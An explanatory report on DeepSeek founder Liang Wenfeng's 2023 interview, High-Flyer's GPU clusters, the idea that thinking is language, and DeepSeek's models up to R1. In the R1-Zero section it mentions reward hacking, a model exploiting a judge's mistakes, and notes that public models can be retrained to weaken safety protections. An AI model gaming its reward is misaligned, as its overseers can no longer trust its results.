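# Liang Wenfeng's 2023 interview "The Madness of High-Flyer" and DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI

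## High-Flyer, its computers and the founding of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It builds large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and reason in words. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the models. Specialists call this practice open weights, but Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, and most of the press call it open source, although DeepSeek does not release its training data.

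Liang made his fortune in finance. He co-founded High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative hedge fund, meaning that computer models rather than human managers decide what it buys and sells. In May 2023, when DeepSeek had been named but had not yet released a model, he told the business publication Waves (暗涌), part of the Chinese media company 36Kr, why such a fund wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this report, AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Liang gave no strict definition. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the article based on the interview, Yu Lili (2023) referred simply to AI at a "real human-level".

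### Liang and his fund

Liang was born in Guangdong province in 1985. He earned a bachelor's degree in electronic information engineering from Zhejiang University in 2007 and a master's in 2010, with a thesis on tracking moving objects through a cheap camera. Yu writes that he studied AI there, which fairly describes his thesis but not his degree. By her account, he was sure by 2008 that AI would change the world, when few people believed this. After graduating, he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu instead of joining a large technology company, and tried to apply AI in one field after another until it worked in finance.

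Liang started his first investment company in 2013 with Xu Jin, another Zhejiang University graduate. Yu dates High-Flyer to 2015, while other accounts give February 2016. The dates refer to different legal entities of the same business. According to Yu, the fund stood out in China because nobody on its founding team had worked for an American or European hedge fund, whereas the founders of almost all its leading competitors had.

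High-Flyer managed more than 10 billion yuan by 2019. In August 2021 its assets briefly passed 100 billion yuan, or about US$15 billion, as Xinmin Weekly (2025) recounts, and people in the industry counted it among the "four kings" of Chinese quantitative trading. At the end of 2021 High-Flyer apologised to its investors for heavy losses, and The Edge Singapore reports that its assets shrank by more than a third from a peak of more than US$12 billion. The 100 billion yuan in Yu's article is therefore a peak figure, and High-Flyer was smaller, though still rich, when Liang spoke to her in 2023.

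### Firefly I and Firefly II

Training a neural network requires repeating the same simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this much faster than ordinary processors because they carry out thousands of operations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for them, and its A100 was the leading chip for AI work when High-Flyer built its largest machine.

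Liang told Yu that the fund went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, to 1,000 in 2019 and later to 10,000. It set up a separate AI company in 2019 and built a supercomputer called Firefly I (萤火一号), with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. Firefly II (萤火二号) followed two years later. Yu writes that it cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 A100s, which is roughly 100,000 yuan per GPU, compared with about 180,000 for Firefly I.

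DeepSeek's engineers published a description of the second machine in August 2024, with Liang among the authors. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cluster was built in 2021 and has 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers of eight cards each. These figures match the size and date Yu gives, though they come from the company itself. Her price is harder to check because the paper gives costs in relative terms, reporting that the cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard equipment would have.

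In 2022 the cluster had only 5,000 A100s, in 625 servers. High-Flyer probably began building it in 2021 and added more GPUs later, so the common statement that the company stockpiled 10,000 A100s in 2021 oversimplifies the timeline.

High-Flyer kept the cost low by accepting slower servers. Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, joins eight GPUs through very fast direct links and has nine network cards. High-Flyer bought the plainer version of the A100, which plugs into a standard PCIe slot, and gave each server of eight GPUs a single network card. An and colleagues measured these servers at about 83% of the DGX's speed on matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training. Each server cost 60% as much as a DGX and used about 60% of the power.

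The weak point of such a design is communication. When many GPUs train one model together, each commonly gets a copy of the model and a different slice of the data, and works out how its copy should change. The machines must add up these corrections before the next step to keep the copies identical, and if the connections are slow, the GPUs sit idle while they wait. High-Flyer's engineers wrote software called HFReduce, which does the adding on the servers' ordinary processors while the GPUs keep computing. They also divided the network into two zones with only a few links between them. Their cluster needed 122 switches, while An and colleagues estimate that a DGX cluster of the same size would have needed 1,320.

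High-Flyer did not design any of this for chatbots. An and colleagues explain that the plainer cards were enough in 2021, when many widely used neural networks had fewer than a billion parameters (the individual weights of a network) and needed little memory. When large language models arrived, the engineers added direct bridges between the cards. The need for this rewiring qualifies one of the best-known lines in Yu's article, that on computing power alone High-Flyer had a ticket to train its own ChatGPT earlier than the big Chinese companies.

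Liang told Yu that curiosity was the main reason for the purchase, but not everyone around him saw the point of it. In *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, Ma (2025) cites a Financial Times account in which a business partner recalls Liang's plan for a cluster of 10,000 chips. His partners thought that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

### Why 10,000 A100s mattered in spring 2023

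By the time of the interview, a Chinese company could no longer easily buy such a machine. The United States restricted exports of the A100 and more powerful chips to China in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, companies everywhere began looking for GPUs to build something similar, and Chinese cloud providers ran short. Yu cites a report by the business outlet Caijing Eleven (财经十一人) that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. Apart from High-Flyer, those she describes were large technology companies.

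Yu adds that people in the industry commonly took 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch, though this was a rule of thumb. An and colleagues write that training large language models takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and they justify bigger clusters partly because researchers often have to train several models at once. A company could have made one copy of ChatGPT with fewer GPUs, but Liang planned to run many experiments, which made a large reserve more useful. After October 2022, such a reserve was also very hard for a newcomer to acquire.

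### From announcement to company

The field was already crowded. Baidu and Alibaba presented their own chatbots in March and April 2023. Start-ups had rushed in too, but Yu writes that by May many of them were changing direction or even retreating now that the large companies had arrived. In her questions to Liang, she mentions start-ups that had given up working only on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. One prominent founder, Wang Huiwen, dropped out altogether. Wang, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, had come out of retirement after ChatGPT's release to start an AI company with $50 million, and he sold it to Meituan before the end of the year.

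High-Flyer moved in the opposite direction. Liang said that it had started hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. The public announcement came in April 2023: High-Flyer would set up a new body to study AGI, and would not use the results to trade stocks. Yu dates the announcement to 11 April, while other accounts give 14 April. High-Flyer decorated it with a piece of advice to young filmmakers, to be insanely ambitious and insanely sincere, which it credited to the French director François Truffaut. (Cosmia Nebula, who translated the interview into English, could not confirm that Truffaut ever said it.)

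In May High-Flyer named the new organisation DeepSeek (深度求索). An initial team was in place by the time of the interview, and Liang said that High-Flyer would lend it some people at first because it was short of staff. The company was legally founded on 17 July 2023 as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd., about two months after Liang told Yu in May that he and his colleagues had created a new company. Histories of DeepSeek can therefore give April, May or July 2023 as its beginning without contradicting each other.

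### The interview and its English versions

Waves published the interview on 23 May 2023 under the title 疯狂的幻方. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote it and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited it. It has a long introduction, followed by questions and answers in four parts on the decision to do research, the GPU reserve and its cost, the conditions for innovation, and the "madness" of the title. Yu presents it as Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business.

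The prices of the two Firefly machines, the 100 billion yuan figure and the line about a ticket to ChatGPT all come from Yu's introduction, not from Liang's answers, which contain fewer numbers. Anyone quoting them should credit Yu.

The interview has two English versions. Cosmia Nebula, who calls the publication "DarkWaves", translated the whole text, including the introduction, in an informal style with notes in brackets. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published the other version, Lily Ottinger's *From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker*, on 9 December 2024 as the second part of a series of translations about AI labs. Later biographies of Liang cite Ottinger's piece for the flat in Chengdu and the 10,000 A100s. Both details appear in the May 2023 interview, which is good evidence that she worked from it.

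Sums of money in Nebula's translation need some care. Yu's introduction mentions a friend who once tried to recruit Liang to build flying machines in Shenzhen and later founded what Nebula renders as "a $100 million company called DJI". DJI is the world's largest maker of consumer drones and was worth many times that amount. The error most likely came from converting Chinese units, which group large numbers by ten thousand and by a hundred million, so the figure is best left unquoted.

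A second pair of figures also looks wrong. In Nebula's version, Yu writes that it takes 50 million yuan (about US$7 million at the time) to get started on a large model and around 10 million yuan to train one once. But in the conversation itself, Yu puts the cost of entry at $300 million. If the first two sums were originally in dollars, the gap would be much smaller, but there would still be one.

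A bigger risk is confusing two interviews. Liang spoke to Yu again in July 2024, after DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. This second interview is the one most English readers know, through ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. It appeared on 27 November 2024, twelve days before Ottinger's piece, so ChinaTalk's English readers saw the two interviews in reverse order. Nebula's translations of both are on a single page, one after the other, which makes it easy to quote a sentence from the wrong year.

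Errors of this kind were common once DeepSeek became famous. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025) dates both interviews to 2023. Xinmin Weekly runs together, without dates, Liang's 2023 comparison of buying GPUs to buying a piano for a family that is eager to play and his 2024 explanation of why a DeepSeek model surprised Silicon Valley. It also introduces the company's founding with his remark that China needs someone at the technical frontier. DeepSeek had released nothing in May 2023, but when he made that remark, a year after the founding, its models were in use and its larger competitors had followed its prices.

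## What Liang argued in May 2023

Yu asked Liang whether the new company, DeepSeek, would train a general model or one for a single industry, such as finance. He answered, "We're going to do AGI." He said that large language models were probably a necessary step toward AGI and already showed early signs of it, so DeepSeek would start with language and take up vision and other abilities later. The closest he came to defining AGI was the phrase "human-like" AI (类人的人工智能), which doesn't specify how much of human ability a system has to match.

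Liang said DeepSeek would do research rather than make products for particular industries or rush to design applications on top of its models. The company planned to replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to study how the model worked along the way. Liang thought the small, scattered needs of individual industries would suit flexible start-ups in the long run, but in 2023 established companies controlled those markets.

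When Yu asked Liang why he put research first, Liang cited curiosity. His immediate example was the unsolved puzzles of GPT-4, and his more distant one was a conjecture about the human mind.

### Does thinking happen in language?

Liang suggested that "the essence of human intelligence may be language". He said that when people believe they are thinking, they may be weaving language in their heads. If so, human-like AGI could emerge from a language model. He hedged carefully, using the word 可能 ("may") four times in the Chinese passage. Nebula's translation omits it from the sentence about weaving language, which makes him sound surer than he was. Later in the interview he said the team was most excited about finding out whether the conjecture was true.

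A language model learns to continue a text. Liang argued that if human thought is also a kind of continuing text, done silently, then a model that becomes good enough at this task will think the way people do.

Neuroscientists have gathered a good deal of evidence against the premise. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews about twenty years of it. In a typical experiment, researchers scan a person's brain during a language task, such as reading sentences, and during a similar task without language. The areas that respond more to language form a network in the left hemisphere. This network handles word meanings and grammar in speech, writing and sign. The researchers then scan the person doing something else, such as arithmetic or working out what another person believes.

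If thinking were a matter of weaving language, the language network should be busy during these tasks. Instead, other networks do the work. One responds to mathematics, some kinds of logic and unfamiliar problems, and another to reasoning about other people's minds. "Your language system is basically silent when you do all sorts of thinking," Fedorenko says in MIT News' *What is language for?*

Brain damage provides a more direct test, because it shows what people can still do without language. Fedorenko and colleagues cite many patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or injury, who have trouble with both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, make plans and reason about cause and effect. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities have few problems with basic language. Language therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient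 for thought.

This counts heavily against Liang's version of the idea, which equates thinking with language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that such sweeping claims are the easiest to falsify, but they leave more room for weaker ones. Their conclusion concerns mature brains, and they call the evidence on whether language helps children develop some mental abilities complex and controversial. Liang's remark appeals to the inner voice that many people notice, but this doesn't settle the matter because an inner voice can express thoughts without producing them.

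Watumull disputes the review in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves, a view close to Liang's. But he relies on aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory, and the evidence from patients with aphasia is stronger.

The conclusion may be right even if the premise is wrong. Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), a linguist at the University of Macau, defends the conclusion on other grounds in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?"). He recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models cannot lead to AGI, endorsed the paper by Fedorenko and colleagues. Yuan takes the endorsement as part of LeCun's case. He accepts the neuroscience but does not think it supports LeCun's view. He argues that people write down what they know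 about the world, whatever form their thoughts took, so a machine can learn about the world from their texts.

Yuan illustrates this with tables. From the first 500 sentences containing the Chinese word for "table" in a large corpus, he picked 33. They are enough to show that tables have legs, tops and drawers, that people eat and write at them and hide under them, and that things fall off and break when someone knocks a table over. A language model trains on vastly more text. Yuan also draws on an argument by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, that a network has to capture something of the reality that produced the text to predict the next word really well.

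Yuan compares a language model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know objects only by their shadows, and he grants that the model's picture of the world is approximate and sometimes distorted. He considers it especially important to train on video and other media as well, because much human knowledge is never put into words.

Yuan's argument supports Liang's strategy better than Liang's own did, and it fits Liang's plan to add vision. But it changes what DeepSeek could learn. A language model with human-like abilities would show that a machine can develop them through text, but not that people think in language. Building one could therefore never fully test the conjecture as Liang stated it.

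Liang's emphasis changed over time. In July 2024 he told Yu that natural language was one of three bets. The other two were mathematics and code, and multimodality (working with images and other media as well as text). In May 2026 he gave investors a long talk, known only from leaked minutes that DeepSeek has not confirmed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes the talk's central idea as a link between automated learning and general intelligence.

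### Paying for research without a business case

Liang told Yu that copying an existing model is cheap. A company can start from published papers or open-source code and train only a few times, or fine-tune someone else's released model. Research costs more because it needs "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", and therefore more computing power and more capable people. To learn whether a new design helps, for example, researchers must train one model with it and one without, and many ideas fail.

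Yu's introduction gives costs of US$50 million to get started and more than US$10 million for each training run. These figures are in dollars in the Chinese original, but Nebula's translation has yuan. At that price, ten full-sized runs would cost more than US$100 million. Researchers can save money by trying ideas on small models first, but Liang remarked that after small experiments they always want to do larger ones. He did not dispute Yu's higher estimate of the cost of entry, two or three hundred million dollars in the Chinese, and he gave no budget of his own.

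Liang said he probably could not find a commercial reason for the project, because basic research returns little for what it costs. He added that OpenAI's early investors could not have been thinking about their returns either, and must have wanted to see the work done. The comparison is fair for the earliest backers, since OpenAI began as a non-profit. Liang justified the project by saying that High-Flyer wanted to do it and was able to, which made the company one of the most suitable candidates.

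Liang therefore expected little from venture capital. He had talked to possible funders and found that many venture firms were wary of research, because they need to sell their stakes eventually and so want products soon. He called High-Flyer "one of our funders", which suggests that he still hoped for others. DeepSeek's first outside round came only in 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). High-Flyer had a research budget, and it also set aside several hundred million yuan a year for donations to charities, some of which Liang said it could redirect if necessary. He reckoned that DeepSeek, with its computers and engineers, already had half of what it needed.

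When Yu objected that the GPU cluster burned money, Liang said that money alone might not be the measure of something exciting. In the interview's best-known comparison, he likened the cluster to a piano bought by a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it. Xinmin Weekly links this comparison to his remark about having no commercial reason, but that remark was about DeepSeek's research, while the comparison was about machines that High-Flyer had already bought.

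Liang also thought that GPUs were cheaper to own than people assumed. Yu suggested that they lose 20% of their value each year. Liang had not worked out the figure but believed it was lower, because High-Flyer had sold its old cards second-hand at decent prices. He put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year. At the price Yu gives for the larger cluster, that is roughly 10 million yuan a year.

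Yu raised two suspicions about the fund's motives. The first was that High-Flyer had really built the cluster to predict prices. Liang answered that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that the fund had done a lot of research beyond investing. That research was not entirely separate from finance, since one question was whether a simpler description could capture the whole financial market. The second suspicion was that the fund was talking about AI to advertise itself. Liang replied that High-Flyer had largely stopped raising money from outside investors. That is a reasonable answer if the purpose was to attract clients, but it does not rule out other benefits, such as a better reputation among the engineers he wanted to hire.

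Although DeepSeek is known for its low costs, Liang cared little about thrift in 2023. He told Yu that innovation is "expensive and inefficient" and sometimes involves waste, citing the money OpenAI had burned before its success. He said that cost and efficiency matter most to the poor and to industries that do not depend on innovation. Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* traces the company's efficiency to its parent, a hedge fund, since such funds make money by finding and exploiting inefficiencies. That may be true of the engineering, but it does not match how Liang described innovation to Yu.

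### Sharing the results

When Yu asked about a business model, Liang said DeepSeek was thinking of publishing most of its training results. He wanted even the maker of a small app to be able to use a large model cheaply, and he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. He expected large companies to tie their models to their own platforms, and said DeepSeek's would be different.

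Nebula translates Liang as saying that DeepSeek's models "are open", but the Chinese is 完全自由, "completely free", meaning not bound to anything. Liang talked about open-source code and programmers in the interview, but he never called DeepSeek's own models open-source. He also didn't say whether "most" of the results would include the weights. His flat statement that DeepSeek would not go closed-source came later, in July 2024.

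He said even less about income. Liang said publishing the results could be "combined with commercialization", but did not explain how. A company that gives its models away can still charge for running them, but anyone else with enough GPUs can offer the same service, which Yu did not ask about.

### Young staff and little management

Liang's views on hiring came from High-Flyer, which he said recruited for ability rather than experience and mostly filled its core technical jobs with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He argued that experienced people will tell you without thinking how something should be done, while people without experience have to work it out carefully and may find a solution that suits the present situation better. He did not rule out hiring experienced people, and agreed they were the right choice for a company with short-term goals.

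His main example was about sales. High-Flyer's two leading salespeople were new to the fund industry. One had traded in German machinery and the other had written back-office code for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year and only began to get results in the second. Liang said the fund could wait because it had no performance targets (KPIs) and did not fix commissions in advance. It encouraged sales staff to get to know people and earn their trust. Articles that quote "no KPIs" as a rule for DeepSeek's scientists therefore stretch a remark about selling funds.

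Liang concluded that innovation generally needs as little intervention and management as possible, so that people can try things and make mistakes. He thought managers should give people important tasks and then leave them alone. High-Flyer kept its staff aligned by choosing people who shared its values and through the example managers set in their decisions. It had no written statement of its culture because Liang believed one would get in the way of innovation.

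This was thin evidence that the approach would work at a new AI company. Liang was generalising from one successful fund, and he said that hiring inexperienced people was not necessarily the secret of its success. Training a large model also takes more coordination than selling a fund, since many people have to share the same machines. Evidence on whether the approach worked for research came later.

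### China and the risks of AGI

Liang later became known for his statements about China's place in technology, but the 2023 interview has very little on the subject. He made one direct remark, when Yu asked whether he would recruit from American laboratories. He said that if basic ability, creativity and passion matter more than experience, China has quite a few suitable candidates. A second remark applies to China only by implication. He said that innovation appears only after an economy reaches a certain level of development, because it is costly and wasteful.

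Liang did not talk about catching up with the United States or about a national mission, and neither he nor Yu mentioned the American export controls of October 2022. He did not criticize Chinese companies for making money from technology invented elsewhere until the second interview, and Fortune (2025) correctly dates that criticism to July 2024. His argument that the real gap between Chinese and American AI is between originality and imitation also comes from the second interview.

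Yu did not ask about accidents, misuse, lost jobs or loss of control over AGI, and Liang did not raise these subjects. They were already being discussed publicly, and in March 2023 a widely reported open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that Liang planned to replicate. The only danger he mentioned was monopoly, and his remedy was to spread the technology more widely.

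### Forecasts

Liang made several predictions about the industry that later events could confirm or refute:

- Large companies and start-ups would all have their own large language models by 2024 at the latest.
- Neither group would quickly gain a crushing technical lead, because OpenAI had shown the way and everyone was working from published papers and code.
- Large companies had an advantage, but might not keep investing unless they found uses for their models quickly.
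- The leading start-ups would face the same difficulty in making money as the previous generation of AI companies.
- Building applications on large models would become steadily easier, so start-ups could enter the market at any time in the next 20 years.
- The new wave of AI would certainly produce some new companies, because many large ones had become too slow to respond.

Only the first prediction has a near deadline, and it broadly came true. By July 2024 Yu counted seven Chinese start-ups in the field, while ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were cutting the prices of their own models. It was fairly safe, since Baidu and Alibaba had presented chatbots before he made it. The forecast about technical leads is harder to judge because he did not say how long he meant, and the one about start-ups runs until 2043. Liang gave no date for AGI in the 2023 interview. His estimate of two, five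 or ten years comes from the 2024 interview.

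## From the first models to R1, 2023 to January 2025

DeepSeek released its first language models in late 2023 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In between, it published papers and model weights and paid little attention to products. When Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, DeepSeek was the only one of the seven Chinese start-ups in the field not making consumer applications, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

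### Starting from published designs

The first general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM, came in versions with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. It largely followed the design of Meta's openly released Llama and was trained on two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In January 2024 DeepSeek reported that the larger version beat Meta's Llama 2 70B in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to an abstract that Zegart and Johnston (2025) reprint in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

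Even at this stage, DeepSeek did research it could have skipped if it had only wanted to copy others. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and earlier studies disagreed about the best balance. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, later updated) summarises how DeepSeek looked for it. The engineers chose eight computing budgets and tried ten combinations of model size and data at each, for a total of about 80 small training runs. From the results, they derived formulas for the best model size and amount of text. According to these formulas, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3 times as much text.

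The largest of these trials used 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training the 67-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10²³, more than 2,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Liang had said that such "experiments and comparisons" made research more expensive than copying, but here the small trials also reduced the risk of wasting an expensive run.

### Mixture of experts

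DeepSeek next changed the architecture. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A "dense" model such as DeepSeek LLM uses all its parameters to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. A very large model can therefore need only as much computation as a much smaller one.

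The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-wrote, identified two weaknesses in existing versions. When a model has only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to cover many unrelated kinds of knowledge. Several experts also learn the same common knowledge, which wastes space.

To deal with the first problem, they split each expert into smaller ones and ran more of them at a time, keeping the total computation the same. A model that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations, while splitting each expert into four and using 8 of 64 gives more than 4.4 billion. To deal with the duplication, they set aside a few shared experts that run for every token. They credited an earlier version of shared experts to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022).

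The most informative test compared a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind with DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model. The new model performed about as well with roughly 40% of the computation. Both had trained on two trillion tokens from the same collection, so differences in data could not explain the result.

### Latent attention and the price war

DeepSeek's second architectural change concerned memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and it uses the earlier text to produce each new one. For every earlier token, it needs two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. Recomputing these for each new token would be slow, so the software stores them. In the usual method, multi-head attention, each layer keeps separate keys and values for many parallel "heads". The stored data grows with the text,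 and its size limits how many users a GPU can serve at once.

Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. Suppose *h* is the list of numbers representing a token at some layer. The model multiplies it by a matrix to get a much shorter list, *c* = W₁*h*, and stores *c*. Two other matrices recover the keys and values when needed, as W₂*c* and W₃*c*. Training adjusts all three matrices, so the short list comes to hold the information used in attention. The model also stores one small extra key that records the token's position.

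DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, combined this method with mixture of experts. Yu writes that it cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual method needed. She says the model cost 1 yuan (about US$0.14) per million tokens to run, about one-seventh as much as Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war. Yu said the start-up Zhipu AI had followed within five days, but Liang replied that Zhipu had discounted only an entry-level product. He considered ByteDance the first real follower, because it cut the price of its flagship model to DeepSeek's level, and other large companies then did the same. He believed these companies were selling at a loss, since their models cost more to run. He said DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs, but did not say whether those costs included research.

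Liang said the reaction had surprised him. He had cut prices because the new architecture was cheaper to run and because he thought AI should be affordable to everyone. In 2023 he had similarly hoped that even small apps could use large models.

Liang had forecast in 2023 that large companies and start-ups would all have their own language models by 2024, because newcomers could work from published designs. The forecast had come true, largely for that reason. Yu observed in the second interview that most Chinese companies had copied Llama's architecture. Liang now expected only two or three of the other six start-ups to survive.

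### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models, and a training cost of $5.576 million.

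DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying the GPU-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The main training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage, which taught the model to answer users, took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded the cost of earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

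*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently applies standard formulas to V3's size and data and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure. V3 was therefore cheap to train, but its design still followed the known relationship between computation, model size and data.

Part of the saving came from engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process and use less memory. It also had GPUs compute and exchange data at the same time, as High-Flyer's engineers had done on Firefly II. Another improvement dealt with routers that send too many tokens to a few experts. The usual remedy is a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. V3 instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus that goes down when the expert is overloaded and up when it is underused.

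Zegart and Johnston write that experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. That may be a fair estimate of what a company needs before it can attempt a final training run, but given the calculation above, it cannot be the price of the run itself. ChinaTalk cites analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 GPUs of the H800's generation, about 25 times as many as it used for V3.

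Liang's distinction between copying and research explains most of the confusion about the $5.576 million figure. That is roughly what it would cost to repeat the training run once somebody had worked out how to do it. DeepSeek also had to pay for the research, including the ideas that failed, and it has never published that cost.

### The R1-Zero experiment

In July 2024 Liang described mathematics and code as natural testing grounds for AGI, somewhat like the board game Go. A machine can check its answers in these closed systems, so he thought it might reach a high level by teaching itself. DeepSeek's next major project put this idea into practice.

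Developers usually taught models to reason by giving them worked solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that this limited models, because human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to an answer. They started with a version of V3 that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to answer users. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, instead of worked solutions, and called the resulting model R1-Zero. The details below come from the revised version of their paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025.

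The researchers told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason. A program then compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran code against tests. The model received a reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided a second neural network as the judge because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

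For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training method scored each one against the group. It subtracted the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

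DeepSeek had introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in early 2024. The older standard method needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which saves memory and computation.

Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words that suggest checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" became common only after step 8,000. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned new kinds of reflection at particular stages, but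 they had also doubled the maximum length of its answers at step 8,200, which may explain part of the change.

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed Chinese and English and followed instructions poorly. To build R1, the researchers first trained V3 on thousands of readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected answers. The table compares the models with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from China.

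| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | not reported |

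R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in competitive programming, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Making R1's output readable also lowered its score on the science questions below R1-Zero's.

The extra training for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 at the same assumed rental price. This was on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Here too, the figure excludes preparatory work, including trials DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model.

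In the paper, Guo and colleagues also discuss dangers that Liang had not mentioned in 2023. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and acknowledge that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections. This risk is a drawback of Liang's policy of spreading the technology widely.

### Did R1-Zero test the idea that thinking is language?

At first sight, R1-Zero resembles Liang's picture of thought as weaving language. It solved harder problems after learning to write longer chains of reasoning, without being shown examples of them in this training. This is good evidence for his practical bet that a language model could develop abilities people associate with thinking.

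The R1-Zero experiment is weaker evidence about how the thinking happens. The instructions required the model to write out its reasoning, so the experiment could not show that reasoning has to take this form. R1-Zero was also built on V3. Guo and colleagues say that V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people reasoning. They believe this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the best.

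R1's humanlike tone is even less informative. DeepSeek chose a first-person style because users found it more engaging, and the researchers warn that it mainly reflects their engineering. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. None of this changes the evidence from brain scans and aphasia that people can think without language.

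### China and originality

Liang's views on China, almost absent from the 2023 interview, dominate the one that Waves published on 17 July 2024. He said that as its economy develops, China should contribute to technology instead of free riding. He argued that Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad, and had come to treat progress in AI the same way. People often said that Chinese AI was one or two years behind, but Liang said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation".

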